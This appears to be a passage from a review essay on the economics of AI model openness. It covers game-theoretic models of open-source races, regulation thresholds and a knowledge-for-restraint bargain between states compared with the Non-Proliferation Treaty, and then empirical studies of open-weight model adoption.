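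### Opening in part

In a second version of the model, a lab can choose any degree of openness between 0 and 1, including a partial release such as open weights. Every gain is proportional to the degree of openness. A pure equilibrium, in which no lab randomises, then always exists, because a lab's payoff plotted against its own openness is a straight line or a curve that bends downwards. Its best choices therefore form a single unbroken range, and a standard theorem applies.

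Allowing partial openness changes nothing in the original example, since A loses 3 by opening fully and proportionally less by opening partly. A lab stops part-way only if opening starts to hurt at some point, which can happen when one rival overtakes another. Suppose that A's model gives B only 4 and that C starts at 75. With B and C open and A closed, the positions of A, B and C are 105, 100 and 93. As A opens, its lead over B grows, but C gains on both and draws level with B when A is about 44% open. Beyond that point C is the closest rival and A's lead shrinks, so A does best to stop there, with a lead of 5.9. If A had to choose between fully open and fully closed, it would stay closed, because opening fully would leave it 2 behind C.

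It isn't clear what 44% open would mean for a real model. A single scale of openness also combines things that a lab can release separately. Suppose that 4 of the 6 units A gains from the community come from releasing its developer tools and 2 from releasing its weights, while B would gain 1 from the tools and 8 from the weights. A would release the tools, keep the weights closed and lead B by 8 instead of 5. In general, a lab in this model would release each component that brings it more from the community than it gives the best rival. Some closed labs similarly publish tools and papers, although hiring and reputation could also explain that.

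### What the hardness result covers

Mladenovic and colleagues prove that when labs choose only between open and closed, it is NP-hard to decide whether the game has a pure equilibrium other than the one in which every lab is closed. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, a large family that includes many problems with no known fast method.

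The proof translates a logic puzzle into a race. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true or false to a list of variables can satisfy every clause in a list, each of which can be satisfied in three ways. Each variable has its own lab, which opens to set the variable to true. Each clause also has its own lab, which moves to the front of the race if the clause fails. The variable labs are far behind and can improve their payoffs only by holding back the front-runner. They do this best by satisfying every clause, so solving the race would also solve the puzzle.

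The theorem concerns how the computation needed grows as the number of labs increases without limit. Three labs have only the eight combinations of choices in the table above, and ten labs have 1,024, which a computer can check almost instantly. Since few real labs are near the frontier, the theorem gives no reason to think they can't work out where their rivals will end up. Not knowing the gains is much more likely to hold them back. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest a version in which labs are uncertain about the gains, and public commitments to open a model could then affect what rivals do.

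The theorem also does not settle whether any pure equilibrium exists, a question the authors leave for later work. The proof uses unusual races in which some labs fall back when another lab opens, so the gains are negative. It is still unknown whether the problem is hard when openness never harms anyone's progress.

The proof also has a gap. The clause labs and one further lab, whose position is fixed, neither gain nor lose by opening, and their openness affects no other lab. So even if the puzzle has no solution, the race has an equilibrium in which the variable labs are closed and one of these other labs opens, which counts as an equilibrium other than the all-closed one. The gap would close if opening slightly reduced the payoffs of the clause labs and the further lab (own calculation).

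For small races, Mladenovic and colleagues rewrite both versions of the game as mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software solves these, but the time needed can grow very quickly as the programs get larger.

### Does the equilibrium maximise progress?

Mladenovic and colleagues define the socially best outcome as the one with the most total progress, measured as the sum of all the labs' positions. This measure does not include safety. They justify it by citing the tradition of adding up utilities, but a lab's position is not its utility in this model. With three labs, the payoffs always add up to the negative of the distance between the first lab and the last (own calculation). That total is −27 in the example's equilibrium and −13 if all three open.

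Their third corollary is meant to identify the equilibria that maximise total progress. Its necessary and sufficient condition is that each lab opens exactly when its community gain is at least as large as the resulting rise in its best rival's position. Apart from ties, this is also the condition for being an equilibrium, so every equilibrium would pass.

The example's equilibrium also satisfies the corollary's condition, since A stays closed when opening would add 6 units to its own progress and 9 to B's. Yet total progress is 283, against 318 if all three labs open. The corollary is wrong because it uses the leader's payoff, which counts B's 9 units as a loss, whereas both those units and C's 20 add to total progress.

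The correct, simpler condition is that an equilibrium reaches the largest total only if every lab chooses to open, apart from labs whose openness adds nothing. This holds as long as none of the gains is negative, because when lab i opens, the total rises by e_i plus everything its rivals gain from its model. In the example, A's openness would add 35 to the total, B's adds 21 and C's adds 12, so more than half of the possible benefit depends on A, the only lab that refuses to open.

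### Playing more than once

The labs in the open-source race choose once, while they are still developing, and what they release does not accumulate. Neither the table of gains nor the payoffs include a later round in which a lab could respond to another's choice. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) instead models when to release a finished system.

Simply repeating the game would do little to get the leader to open. In von Hippel's table, labs could sustain sharing because both did better when both shared. Here the leader's payoff is its lead over the runner-up, and the runner-up's payoff is the negative of that. Whatever helps one hurts the other, so no deal could benefit both. B and C can't press A to open by threatening to close, because A would welcome that. A can't punish B and C for opening, because its only alternative to staying closed is to open too, which would help them.

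Repetition matters more if each round starts where the last one ended. Suppose that it does, that the gains stay the same and that the labs look only one round ahead. This version leaves out each lab's own research because it adds the same amount to everyone.

| Round | Labs that open | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| 1 | B and C | 105 | 100 | 78 |
| 2 | B and C | 110 | 110 | 96 |
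| 3 | B and C | 115 | 120 | 114 |
| 4 | C | 117 | 124 | 120 |

A's lead is gone after two rounds, and B takes over in the third. In the fourth round B closes its model, as A did when it led, because its best rival, now C, would otherwise gain 12 from the model and move 2 ahead. C keeps releasing its own model, but by this stage the assumption of fixed gains has become implausible. C's model still adds only 4 to B each round, even though C has almost caught up.

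With a shared stock, A and C could still use B's releases after B closed, which might help C improve faster. A far-sighted B might then close before the third round, or never open. But the outside developers who gather around B's model might be hard to win back once B has closed it, which would be a reason to stay open. The winner-takes-all model can't be used to weigh these effects against each other.

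### A customer who can leave

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), openness puts an established developer at risk of losing a customer. The developer sells access to its model to a deployer, a company that turns it into a product. In the second of two periods, a new developer arrives with a competing model. Openness makes the established model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. But it also produces public knowledge and tools that make the newcomer's model cheaper to adapt.

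The deployer gets better at working with the established model as it uses it more, an effect called the data flywheel. In the basic setup, none of this experience transfers to the newcomer's model. The deployer stays with the established model if the strength of this learning, multiplied by its use of the model in the first period, is at least as large as the developer's openness in that period.

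If learning is weak, the developer charges a high fee, opens its model fully and lets the deployer leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. If learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness to hold on to the deployer (Defend). If learning is very strong, it cuts the fee to encourage use, and the extra experience lets it open up again without losing the deployer (Dominate). With the values from one of the paper's illustrations, openness drops from its maximum of 1.5 to 0.32 when the strength of learning passes 0.19. It then rises gradually to 0.42 and jumps to 1.14 when the strength reaches 0.24 (own calculation).

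So a developer may open its model because it expects to lose or because it feels safe, and keep it closed in between. In the open-source race, a leader's choice depends on how much its model helps the next lab, regardless of the size of its lead, unless another lab overtakes the runner-up. Xu and colleagues mention Meta, which made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 and then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, and OpenAI, which added open-weight models while keeping its flagship models closed. Either theory could account for these cases, but neither has been fitted to them.

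In the two-period model, both developers open fully in the final period, because there is no later competitor for openness to help. In the two-lab table, by contrast, a known end made labs stop sharing. Xu and colleagues require that a developer can't become less open over time, but this restriction never binds because both developers are fully open at the end.

A rule that forced the developer to open fully from the start could backfire. The developer would have no way to keep the deployer, so it would charge the high fee instead of the low one, and the deployer would do less in the first period even though the model was easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the loss outweighs the second-period benefit of an easier switch. With the same illustrative values, the rule lowers welfare only when the strength of learning is between 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of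 the range they study (own calculation). The trap can also disappear if the deployer can carry its experience over to another model.

### A regulator's threshold

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, include no rival developers. A single developer, the generalist, has a general-purpose model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second company, the specialist, adapts the model to a particular field, and the two bargain over how to divide the revenue. More openness makes the specialist's work cheaper, but the generalist loses licence fees and gains only some reputation in return. A regulator sets the openness threshold above which a model counts as open source, and a penalty for models that fall short.

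Without regulation, the better the generalist's initial model, the more the generalist prefers to keep it closed, because a strong model earns plenty without the specialist's improvements. A generalist with a weak model needs those improvements, so it often opens the model in part. This result fits the evidence that labs open their better models less often, and it doesn't require a race. The generalist is protecting its licence fees, whereas the leader in the open-source race closes its model to stay ahead. An observer who sees only that strong models are closed can't tell which motive is responsible.

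They do call for different policies. The generalist complies with the threshold only if the penalty is at least:

threshold × [(its revenue share − reputation gain − running cost) × final performance + initial performance]

Suppose the generalist gets half of the revenue, reputation is worth 0.15 and running costs are 0.01 per unit of performance, and the threshold is 0.5. If the specialist adds little, the penalty needed to open a model is about 0.67 times its performance (own calculation). A fixed penalty would therefore open weak models and leave the strongest closed.

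When the penalty is too small relative to the threshold, the generalist pays it and leaves the model no more open than before. The generalist's payoff falls, and the specialist can end up with a smaller share of the revenue. If both the threshold and the penalty are very high, the generalist withdraws the model, which Qiu and colleagues regard as the worst outcome. But for weak models, a moderate rule can leave both companies better off. The generalist opens its model as far as the threshold requires, the specialist improves it a great deal, and the generalist bargains for a larger share of the revenue, which makes up for what it spent on opening.

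## Sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint

In the open-source race, B and C could do nothing to make the leader open its model, because whatever helped the runner-up hurt the leader. A deal between rivals needs something that both want. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that both want fewer accidents. The laggard stops pursuing the most powerful technology, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. The paper is a preliminary draft, although GovAI, the research institute that hosts it, lists it as a journal article without naming a journal.

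### Two states on one ladder

Each state has its own stock of knowledge about basic AI, counted in whole discoveries, which plays the part of capability T. Every discovery builds on the one before, so the two states climb the same ladder, and the leader starts some rungs ahead. In changed letters, each period runs in this order:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability p. It may also cause a failure that hurts both states.
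3. Both states learn whether either has reached transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. If one has, neither makes any further moves.
4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how many of its extra discoveries to pass to the other.

Nobody knows in advance which rung is TAI. Each time a state climbs to a rung that neither has reached before, that rung is TAI with probability m, regardless of its height. A state that is behind repeats the leader's steps, so it can't find TAI until it has caught up.

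Failures include accidents, misuse by others and unforeseen effects on international security. Let f be the loss each state expects per period from failures caused by one state's research. If both states do research, each expects to lose 2f per period. The laggard causes no failures when it uses discoveries that the leader has already tested.

Each discovery is worth v in every period from then on. The states split the value of what both know, and the leader keeps the full value of what only it knows:

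leader's payoff = v·T_2/2 + v·(T_1 − T_2)

laggard's payoff = v·T_2/2

T_1 is the leader's stock and T_2 is the laggard's. Research costs and failures reduce these stocks. The first state to reach TAI gains W in every later period, and the other loses D. A leader that shares a discovery gives up v/2 per period, which corresponds to the loss ΔR in von Hippel's table.

### The bargain and its trigger

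Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, so both advance one step and the gap between them stays the same. The leader doesn't share the last discovery, which turns out to be TAI. A trigger strategy enforces the bargain. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research, the two states stop cooperating for good.

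What happens after that depends on the model's parameter values. In a perpetual race, both states do research until one of them reaches TAI. In a limited race, a state gives up once it has fallen far enough behind.

The leader gains because it is certain to reach TAI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, since only one of them is trying out new technology.

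### How far behind the laggard has to be

A laggard very far behind has almost no chance of reaching TAI first, so it does research only for the basic discoveries, each of which brings it v/2 per period from then on. Research is therefore worth its cost if p·δ/(1 − δ)·v/2 exceeds 1 + f (own calculation). If v is too low for that, a distant laggard drops out even if the leader shares nothing.

If v is a little higher, a distant laggard would carry on, but the leader may be willing to share knowledge to make it stop. Withholding one discovery gives the leader an extra v/2 a period until TAI arrives, while the laggard's research lowers the leader's payoff by f a period. The leader therefore prefers to share in exchange for restraint if f is greater than v/2 (own calculation). In both cases a large enough gap ends the race, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. They prove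 that it holds if and only if v is at or below a certain threshold.

Above the threshold, a distant laggard keeps researching and the leader does not care enough to stop it. A deal is then possible only if the laggard is close enough to worry the leader, yet far enough behind to prefer free knowledge to its chance of winning. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Their sufficient conditions are that discoveries come often, that any one of them is unlikely to be TAI, that v lies in a middle range, and that the stakes W + D are high. They reached these conditions partly by numerical computation, so this result is less well supported than the first. If v is higher still, no deal is possible at any gap.

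Higher stakes help make a deal possible. When v is in the middle range, there is always some gap at which the laggard would accept a deal, so the outcome depends on whether the leader would accept it too. The more the leader stands to lose if the laggard overtakes it, the larger the gap at which it still finds sharing worthwhile.

### A deal that works only at a gap of two

One numerical case has δ = 0.95, p = 0.4, m = 0.1, f = 0.25, v = 0.9, W = 1 and D = 4. Stafford and Trager report that the laggard would break the deal at a gap of one discovery and the leader would break it at a gap of three or more, so the deal holds only at a gap of two. The next table gives the size of each side's incentive to break the deal, calculated for this report from the model's rules, in units of the cost of one period's research.

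| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 12% | 7.8 | −1.3 |

At a gap of two, the leader gains less from the deal than it spends on a single period of research, so the deal would fail if the parties disagreed much about the numbers. If v were below about 0.81 instead of 0.9, a gap of three would also work, and if v were between 0.33 and 0.5, any gap of two or more would work. If v were above about 1.03, no gap would work (own calculation).

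With D at 1 instead of 4, Stafford and Trager find that the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse, because losing the race would no longer be bad enough for it to accept the deal for the sake of certainty.

The idea that a laggard may give up is older than AI races. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower with almost as good a chance as the leader still drops out unless it can jump ahead. Laboratory patent races run by Kassab and Xie (2025) give this mixed support. Players who were level put in the most effort and followers the least, but players also invested more after receiving spillovers in the previous round. If states reacted the same way, the knowledge a leader shared might tempt the laggard back into the race.

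*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' position in the race influenced how often they chose unsafe development, but that the opponent's previous action was the strongest predictor. These findings come from exploratory analyses, and neither of the two preregistered hypotheses was supported. They suggest that people retaliate, as a trigger strategy requires, and that a player who falls behind may take more risks.

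### Why money may fail where knowledge works

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, the gap widens because the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard learns nothing. In the numerical case, the gap would grow from two to about six within ten periods, and the laggard's chance of winning a race would fall from 24% to less than 6% (own calculation).

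As the gap widens, the leader has less to fear and is willing to compensate the laggard less. In a limited race, the gap eventually grows so wide that the laggard would give up anyway, and the leader can then stop compensating it. The laggard foresees this and would rather start racing just before that point. The leader foresees that in turn and would stop a step earlier, and so on back to the first transfer, so the states never make the deal. If the leader instead compensates the laggard with knowledge, the gap stays constant and the laggard's threat to resume racing is as strong in the fiftieth period as in the first.

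Stafford and Trager find cases in which offering either knowledge or money works, and cases in which only money does. Only knowledge works when basic discoveries come quickly and TAI is a long way off. If discoveries are rare, the payments can last so long that the laggard has no reason to break off the deal early.

They also mention that the leader could let the laggard use its technology without explaining how it works, for instance through an online service. That would probably resemble payment in money, because the laggard would benefit from the technology without moving up the ladder.

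### Free-riding by agreement

In this model, the laggard agrees to free-ride. It gives up its own research in exchange for the leader's discoveries, and the leader can stop sharing them if the laggard breaks the agreement. Access is conditional, as in a members-only pool, but the condition is restraint. Cheating therefore means doing research in secret, which in the other models would contribute to progress.

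The leader can trade only knowledge the laggard can't get elsewhere, so developers that release their models to everyone weaken the leader's offer. Knowledge may also leak from the leader itself. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of compute growth and AI agreements, the laggard learns from the leader without any deal while it is behind. A leader in that position could withhold only the knowledge that doesn't leak.

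In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing doesn't speed up the leader, and it leads the laggard to stop, so total research falls. The frontier hardly slows down, though, because the laggard's research mostly repeats what the leader has done and speeds up the search for TAI only while the two are level. In the numerical case with a gap of two, TAI arrives after 25 periods on average under the deal and after 23.5 in a race (own calculation). The deal's main effect is to cut the expected number of failures by nearly half.

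This depends on both states climbing the same ladder. If they were pursuing different lines of research, the laggard might find something the leader had missed, so stopping it would delay TAI by more. The leader could also learn from the laggard, which the model rules out.

Under the deal, the laggard moves up 0.36 rungs a period, nearly as fast as the 0.4 it would manage by itself, and pays nothing. In exchange, it gives up a 24% chance of reaching TAI first. With these numbers, it would still be better off if all research stopped. Compared with a halt, it loses 2.4 under the deal and 4.7 in a race, whereas the leader gains 37 under the deal (own calculation). The laggard accepts because a race would be worse, but a state with any hope of changing the terms might hold out for more.

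### When one side can hide

So far, each state has been able to see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption for one state at a time. In the first extension, the laggard can do research in secret. It can't make much use of its findings without revealing that it has cheated, and a failure would also give it away. If its research goes badly, it still receives the leader's discoveries.

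For some parameter values, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. For others the deal holds, for example when TAI is likely to take a long time or when failures are likely or very harmful. Even a laggard that could cheat without being caught would sometimes prefer to keep the deal, because it receives the basic discoveries either way and complying saves it the cost of research.

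In the second extension, the leader can hide its discoveries. The laggard can no longer insist on one old discovery for each new one, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals instead. The gap between them then varies over time, and after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing left to share when a transfer is due. The laggard can't tell whether the leader has run out or is withholding a discovery, so the deal collapses. The deal can still be worth making when v and p are in a middle range and TAI is unlikely to be the next discovery.

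These tests are strong because one state can't monitor the other at all, but neither covers the case in which both can hide, which seems more realistic for rival governments. Stafford and Trager accept that detecting large-scale cheating will often be necessary in practice. They think such cheating would be visible because it requires hiring people and acquiring resources. Many critics of the nuclear analogy would disagree, since one of their complaints is that AI work is digital and hard to detect.

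*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a related result about agreements to slow down. Racing is a possible outcome however quickly violations are detected, and if the risk of catastrophe is below a certain level, no detection is fast enough for an agreement to hold. Publishing models' capabilities before deployment makes agreements easier to sustain because it shortens the detection lag. The leader in Stafford and Trager's second extension might similarly gain from letting the laggard inspect its progress.

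### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager use the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as their real-world case, with civilian nuclear technology corresponding to basic AI and the bomb to TAI. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons to other states. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. Several, which American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within ten years, insisted on access to peaceful nuclear technology.

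The superpowers revised the draft, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article IV commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. The nuclear powers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most of the others signed because they weren't very close and wanted help with nuclear energy.

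Historians dispute that reading. Dane Swango argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it was not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and it helped some states that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to getting the treaty accepted. They also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that most major suppliers did not make their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements until after India's 1974 nuclear explosion. The model's conditional access therefore fits the later regime better than the original treaty.

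Sharing may also have done some harm. Some of the studies they cite suggest that states receiving civilian help are more likely to pursue weapons, though one, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that signing the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Their model can't produce the first effect, because sharing basic knowledge never makes the laggard keener to race if the gap stays the same. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than observers expected in the 1960s, but protection by nuclear-armed allies also explains part of that. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, admits in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* that the regime has failed to stop several countries, but he still calls it one of the last points of stability.

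According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the treaty's core bargain also includes a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In the model, the leader makes no such commitment and keeps TAI for ever.

The treaty also has no automatic trigger. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the IAEA can inspect and report, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. Under a trigger strategy, each state stops cooperating without waiting for such a decision. But a nuclear power that wanted to punish one of the treaty's many members by ending all help would also have to persuade the other suppliers to stop.

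Another limit is that the bomb already existed when states negotiated the treaty. Stafford and Trager regard this as a simpler version of their model, in which the leader reaches the milestone at once. The difference may be more serious than that, because the laggards in 1968 were giving up a weapon that they understood and others already had, whereas in an AI race they would be letting a rival be first to get something nobody has seen.

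*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage. Stafford and Trager's bargain locks in the leader's advantage, so a laggard that cared about fairness, or distrusted the leader's plans for TAI, would need a larger gap or better terms to accept it than the model suggests.

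Hatz argues that the analogy between nuclear technology and AI can be useful even where the two differ, because we can learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime and an international monopoly, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible.

### Whether knowledge comes in units

Stafford and Trager's model assumes that the leader can share one unit of knowledge and that the laggard then knows one unit more. Sarita Rosenstock names this model in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* when she objects that evidence can't be separated from a framework for interpreting it. She adds that different pieces of knowledge convey different facts, and suggests replacing the single amount with a set of options for what to share and how.

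Stafford and Trager anticipate part of the objection. They acknowledge that they don't study how to measure research gains, and suggest two practical substitutes. The leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. They also count training the laggard's scientists as sharing, which would pass on some of the framework as well as the evidence. Their assumption that a state safely uses whatever it receives is still strong.

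The harder problem is probably absorption. In Cohen and Levinthal's account, a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends on its own research, which the laggard has agreed to stop. If the laggard could use only half of each discovery it received, the gap in the numerical case would widen from two to three after two of the leader's discoveries, or about five periods, and the leader would then prefer to race (own calculation). The leader could pass on two old discoveries for each new one, but both sides would have to agree on how much the laggard had learned. A laggard that lost its researchers would also lose its threat to resume, so compensating it with knowledge would have the same weakness as paying it money.

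The solution may be to let the laggard continue some research. Stafford and Trager note that an agreement could allow work in related areas well short of TAI, just as states without nuclear weapons may study nuclear energy. This would preserve the laggard's ability to absorb shared knowledge, but it would also make secret research easier to disguise.

Modelling sharing as a simple transfer of units also leaves out the need for trust. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. The knowledge most useful to a laggard in AI might be similarly hard to share without revealing more than the leader intended.

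Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, avoids the measurement problem by offering a different reward, access to the most advanced chips. A state could import them only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. Chips can be counted, and a supplier can refuse the next shipment. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item covered by nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. But states also need these chips to train frontier models, so the arrangement depends on inspecting how states use them. Stafford and Trager's laggard, by contrast, does no frontier research.

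Later work also changes what the leader shares. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), sharing safety knowledge signals that a state wants to avoid a race. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes an agreement that commits the follower to the leader's safety research, and the follower can still reach the milestone after the leader does. The leader would then have a reason to keep sharing safety knowledge after winning. Stafford and Trager's game can't represent this because it ends at the first arrival.

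## What data show about openness and who gains from it

Stafford and Trager chose numbers for the value of a discovery and the chance of a failure to illustrate their argument, and the other models get their numbers in much the same way. Researchers can replace some of these numbers with estimates based on open AI models, because anyone can see which models a developer has released, on what terms, and what others have built on them. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), a working paper from the University of Florida, uses such records to estimate what developers gain by opening their models.

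### Ninety-five models and an openness score

Most of the data come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. For each model, Jamison and Yu counted the developers who built on it each month. Their sample covers 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. The monthly count averaged 23 developers per model, with a median of 8. Jamison and Yu measured quality with a benchmark index from 0 to 1, on which the median is 0.17 and the best model in the sample scores 0.575.

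The openness score averages six marks, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for a model's weights, licence, training data and architecture, and for how easily others can run it and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B scores 0.92 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.42. Every model in the data gets full marks for its weights, so the score compares degrees of openness among models that anyone can download, and closed models such as Claude are not included.

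Two of the marks also depend on a model's size. DeepSeek-R1 gets 0 for fine-tuning and 0.5 for running, partly because it needs a lot of hardware, while a smaller model that DeepSeek derived from it gets 1 for both. Small models are easier to adapt whatever their owner's policy is, and the equation used to explain adoption doesn't include size. Some of the apparent effect of openness may therefore be due to size.

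### From downstream developers back to the owner

In the estimated adoption equation, the effect of openness on a model's popularity depends on its quality q:

effect of openness = 6.45 − 14.92·q

Raising one of the six marks by half a point adds 0.083 to the openness score. For a model of median quality, this raises a developer's odds of adopting it by about 39%. For the best model in the sample, it lowers them by about 16%, and the effect turns from positive to negative at a quality of 0.43 (own calculation). Jamison and Yu suggest that openness adds little to strong models because they need too much computing power for most developers to run themselves.

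Owners might open a model further because demand for it is weak, which would distort these estimates. Jamison and Yu reply that owners decide on openness long before release and can't take weights back, so the decision can't respond to a passing change in demand. This argument works well for weights, which don't vary in the sample, but less well for licences, which an owner could rewrite shortly before release. Jamison and Yu also control for fixed differences between owners and between months.

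A second equation describes what the owner gets back. It uses 62 pairs of successive models:

next model's quality = 0.51·(current quality) + 0.0005·(downstream developers) + 0.034·ln(next model's size) + owner effect

Having a hundred more downstream developers is associated with a gain of 0.05 in the quality of the next model, compared with an average quality of about 0.25. A model would need about four and a half times as many parameters to gain as much (own calculation). The average model in this part of the sample had only 24 downstream developers, which corresponds to a gain of 0.012. Jamison and Yu interpret the effect as a knowledge spillover, in which downstream developers find faults, publish fine-tuning recipes and produce data, and the owner uses all this to train its next model. This is close to the community gain in the winner-takes-all model, the only one of that model's gains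 with a numerical estimate.

The link may not be causal. The quality equation has owner effects but no time effects, and over these two years AI models improved everywhere while the Hugging Face community grew. An owner with a rising budget would also attract more developers and build a better next model, even if it learned nothing from them. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the standard errors are based on at most five owners. The estimate also leaves out what rivals learned from the same downstream work, since the equation covers only the owner's next model.

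### Less than half of the cost

In the theory behind the estimates, an owner opens its model until the benefit of a little more openness equals the cost. Openness increases demand for related services, such as cloud hosting, in the short run and leads to a better next model in the long run. The cost comes from making imitation easier, and nobody observes it directly.

Jamison and Yu therefore work in two steps. They first assume that each adopter is worth 2.5 units to the owner, ignore the future, and find the cost that best reproduces the openness scores in the data. They then hold this cost fixed and estimate how much of it short-run and long-run benefits each account for. The estimated short-run value of an adopter falls to 0.03, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the long-run coefficient is large and precisely estimated. They conclude that short-run benefits cover less than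 half of the cost of openness at the time, so owners must be opening their models for the sake of later generations.

The paper gives no table for its "less than half" result, and its printed estimates suggest a much smaller share. For a model of median quality with average openness and an average number of downstream developers, the short-run benefit is about 3% of the cost and the long-run benefit is at most 23% (own calculation). The long-run benefit is seven times the short-run one, as the conclusion requires, but about three quarters of the cost remains unexplained.

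The second step also contradicts the assumption behind the first. Jamison and Yu tried feeding the new value back into the first step, but the procedure was unstable. Starting from 5 instead of 2.5 doubles the cost and both benefits, and starting from 1 shrinks all three almost to nothing. The ratio between the two coefficients changes much less, from about 57,000 to about 50,000 (own calculation), so the relative importance of the two benefits is more believable than the size of either.

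That ratio also rests on limited information. The estimated cost is 105 times the openness score, so the second step is in effect a regression of openness on two measures of benefit. The long-run measure is the short-run one multiplied by the next model's quality and some constants, and the two are hard to tell apart. Jamison and Yu checked their method on simulated data and recovered the right values, but they treated the cost as known, so they tested only the second step.

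For models with a quality above 0.43, more openness reduces adoption, which makes both benefits negative. Their owners should want as little openness as possible, yet some strong models are quite open, possibly because their owners have motives that the equations leave out, such as reputation. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, the Chinese state supports several open developers, partly through a fund of about $8 billion, to lead in AI by 2030.

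The estimated short-run benefit per adopter also differs by owner, and is clear only for Qwen, at 0.62. For DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral it could be zero. The sample contains no closed models, so it can't show why developers open their models at all.

### Models that lead are less likely to open

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) took 86 open and closed language models from a Stanford database and compared each one's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test marked out of 100, with that of the best open model at the time. A 10-point lead went with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would open the model. Once he allowed for this lead, the model's own score made almost no difference to that chance.

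This fits the prediction that followers open first, but it also fits Habibi's explanation that developers are protecting their licence fees. Companies were 14 to 18 points less likely than other organisations to open a model. However, Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to do so than other companies with the same lead. Habibi attributes this to their many products, which a better model would improve. The winner-takes-all model leaves out this benefit because it includes only a lab's position and its gains.

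The data are from the early years of language models, and MMLU scores are now so high that a 10-point lead is hardly possible. But more recent licences suggest the same pattern. @IT reports that Alibaba released a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion parameters under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the version with 2.4 trillion. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, also set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for the weaker Kimi K2.

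Habibi also studied what others do with an open model, using LLaMA, which Meta released to researchers in February 2023. He compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with that of 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the others, depending on the method and the period. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA, but a smaller rise was already visible before then. Habibi is cautious about calling the rise causal, because research on language models was already growing fast and he could not see who used LLaMA.

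Industry researchers' total activity roughly doubled, but their contributions to public code rose by 27%, an increase that could be due to chance. Academics' public contributions rose by 43%. Companies may have been using an open model without sharing much of what they did with it, but the figures are too imprecise to show that companies shared less than academics.

### How far behind open models are

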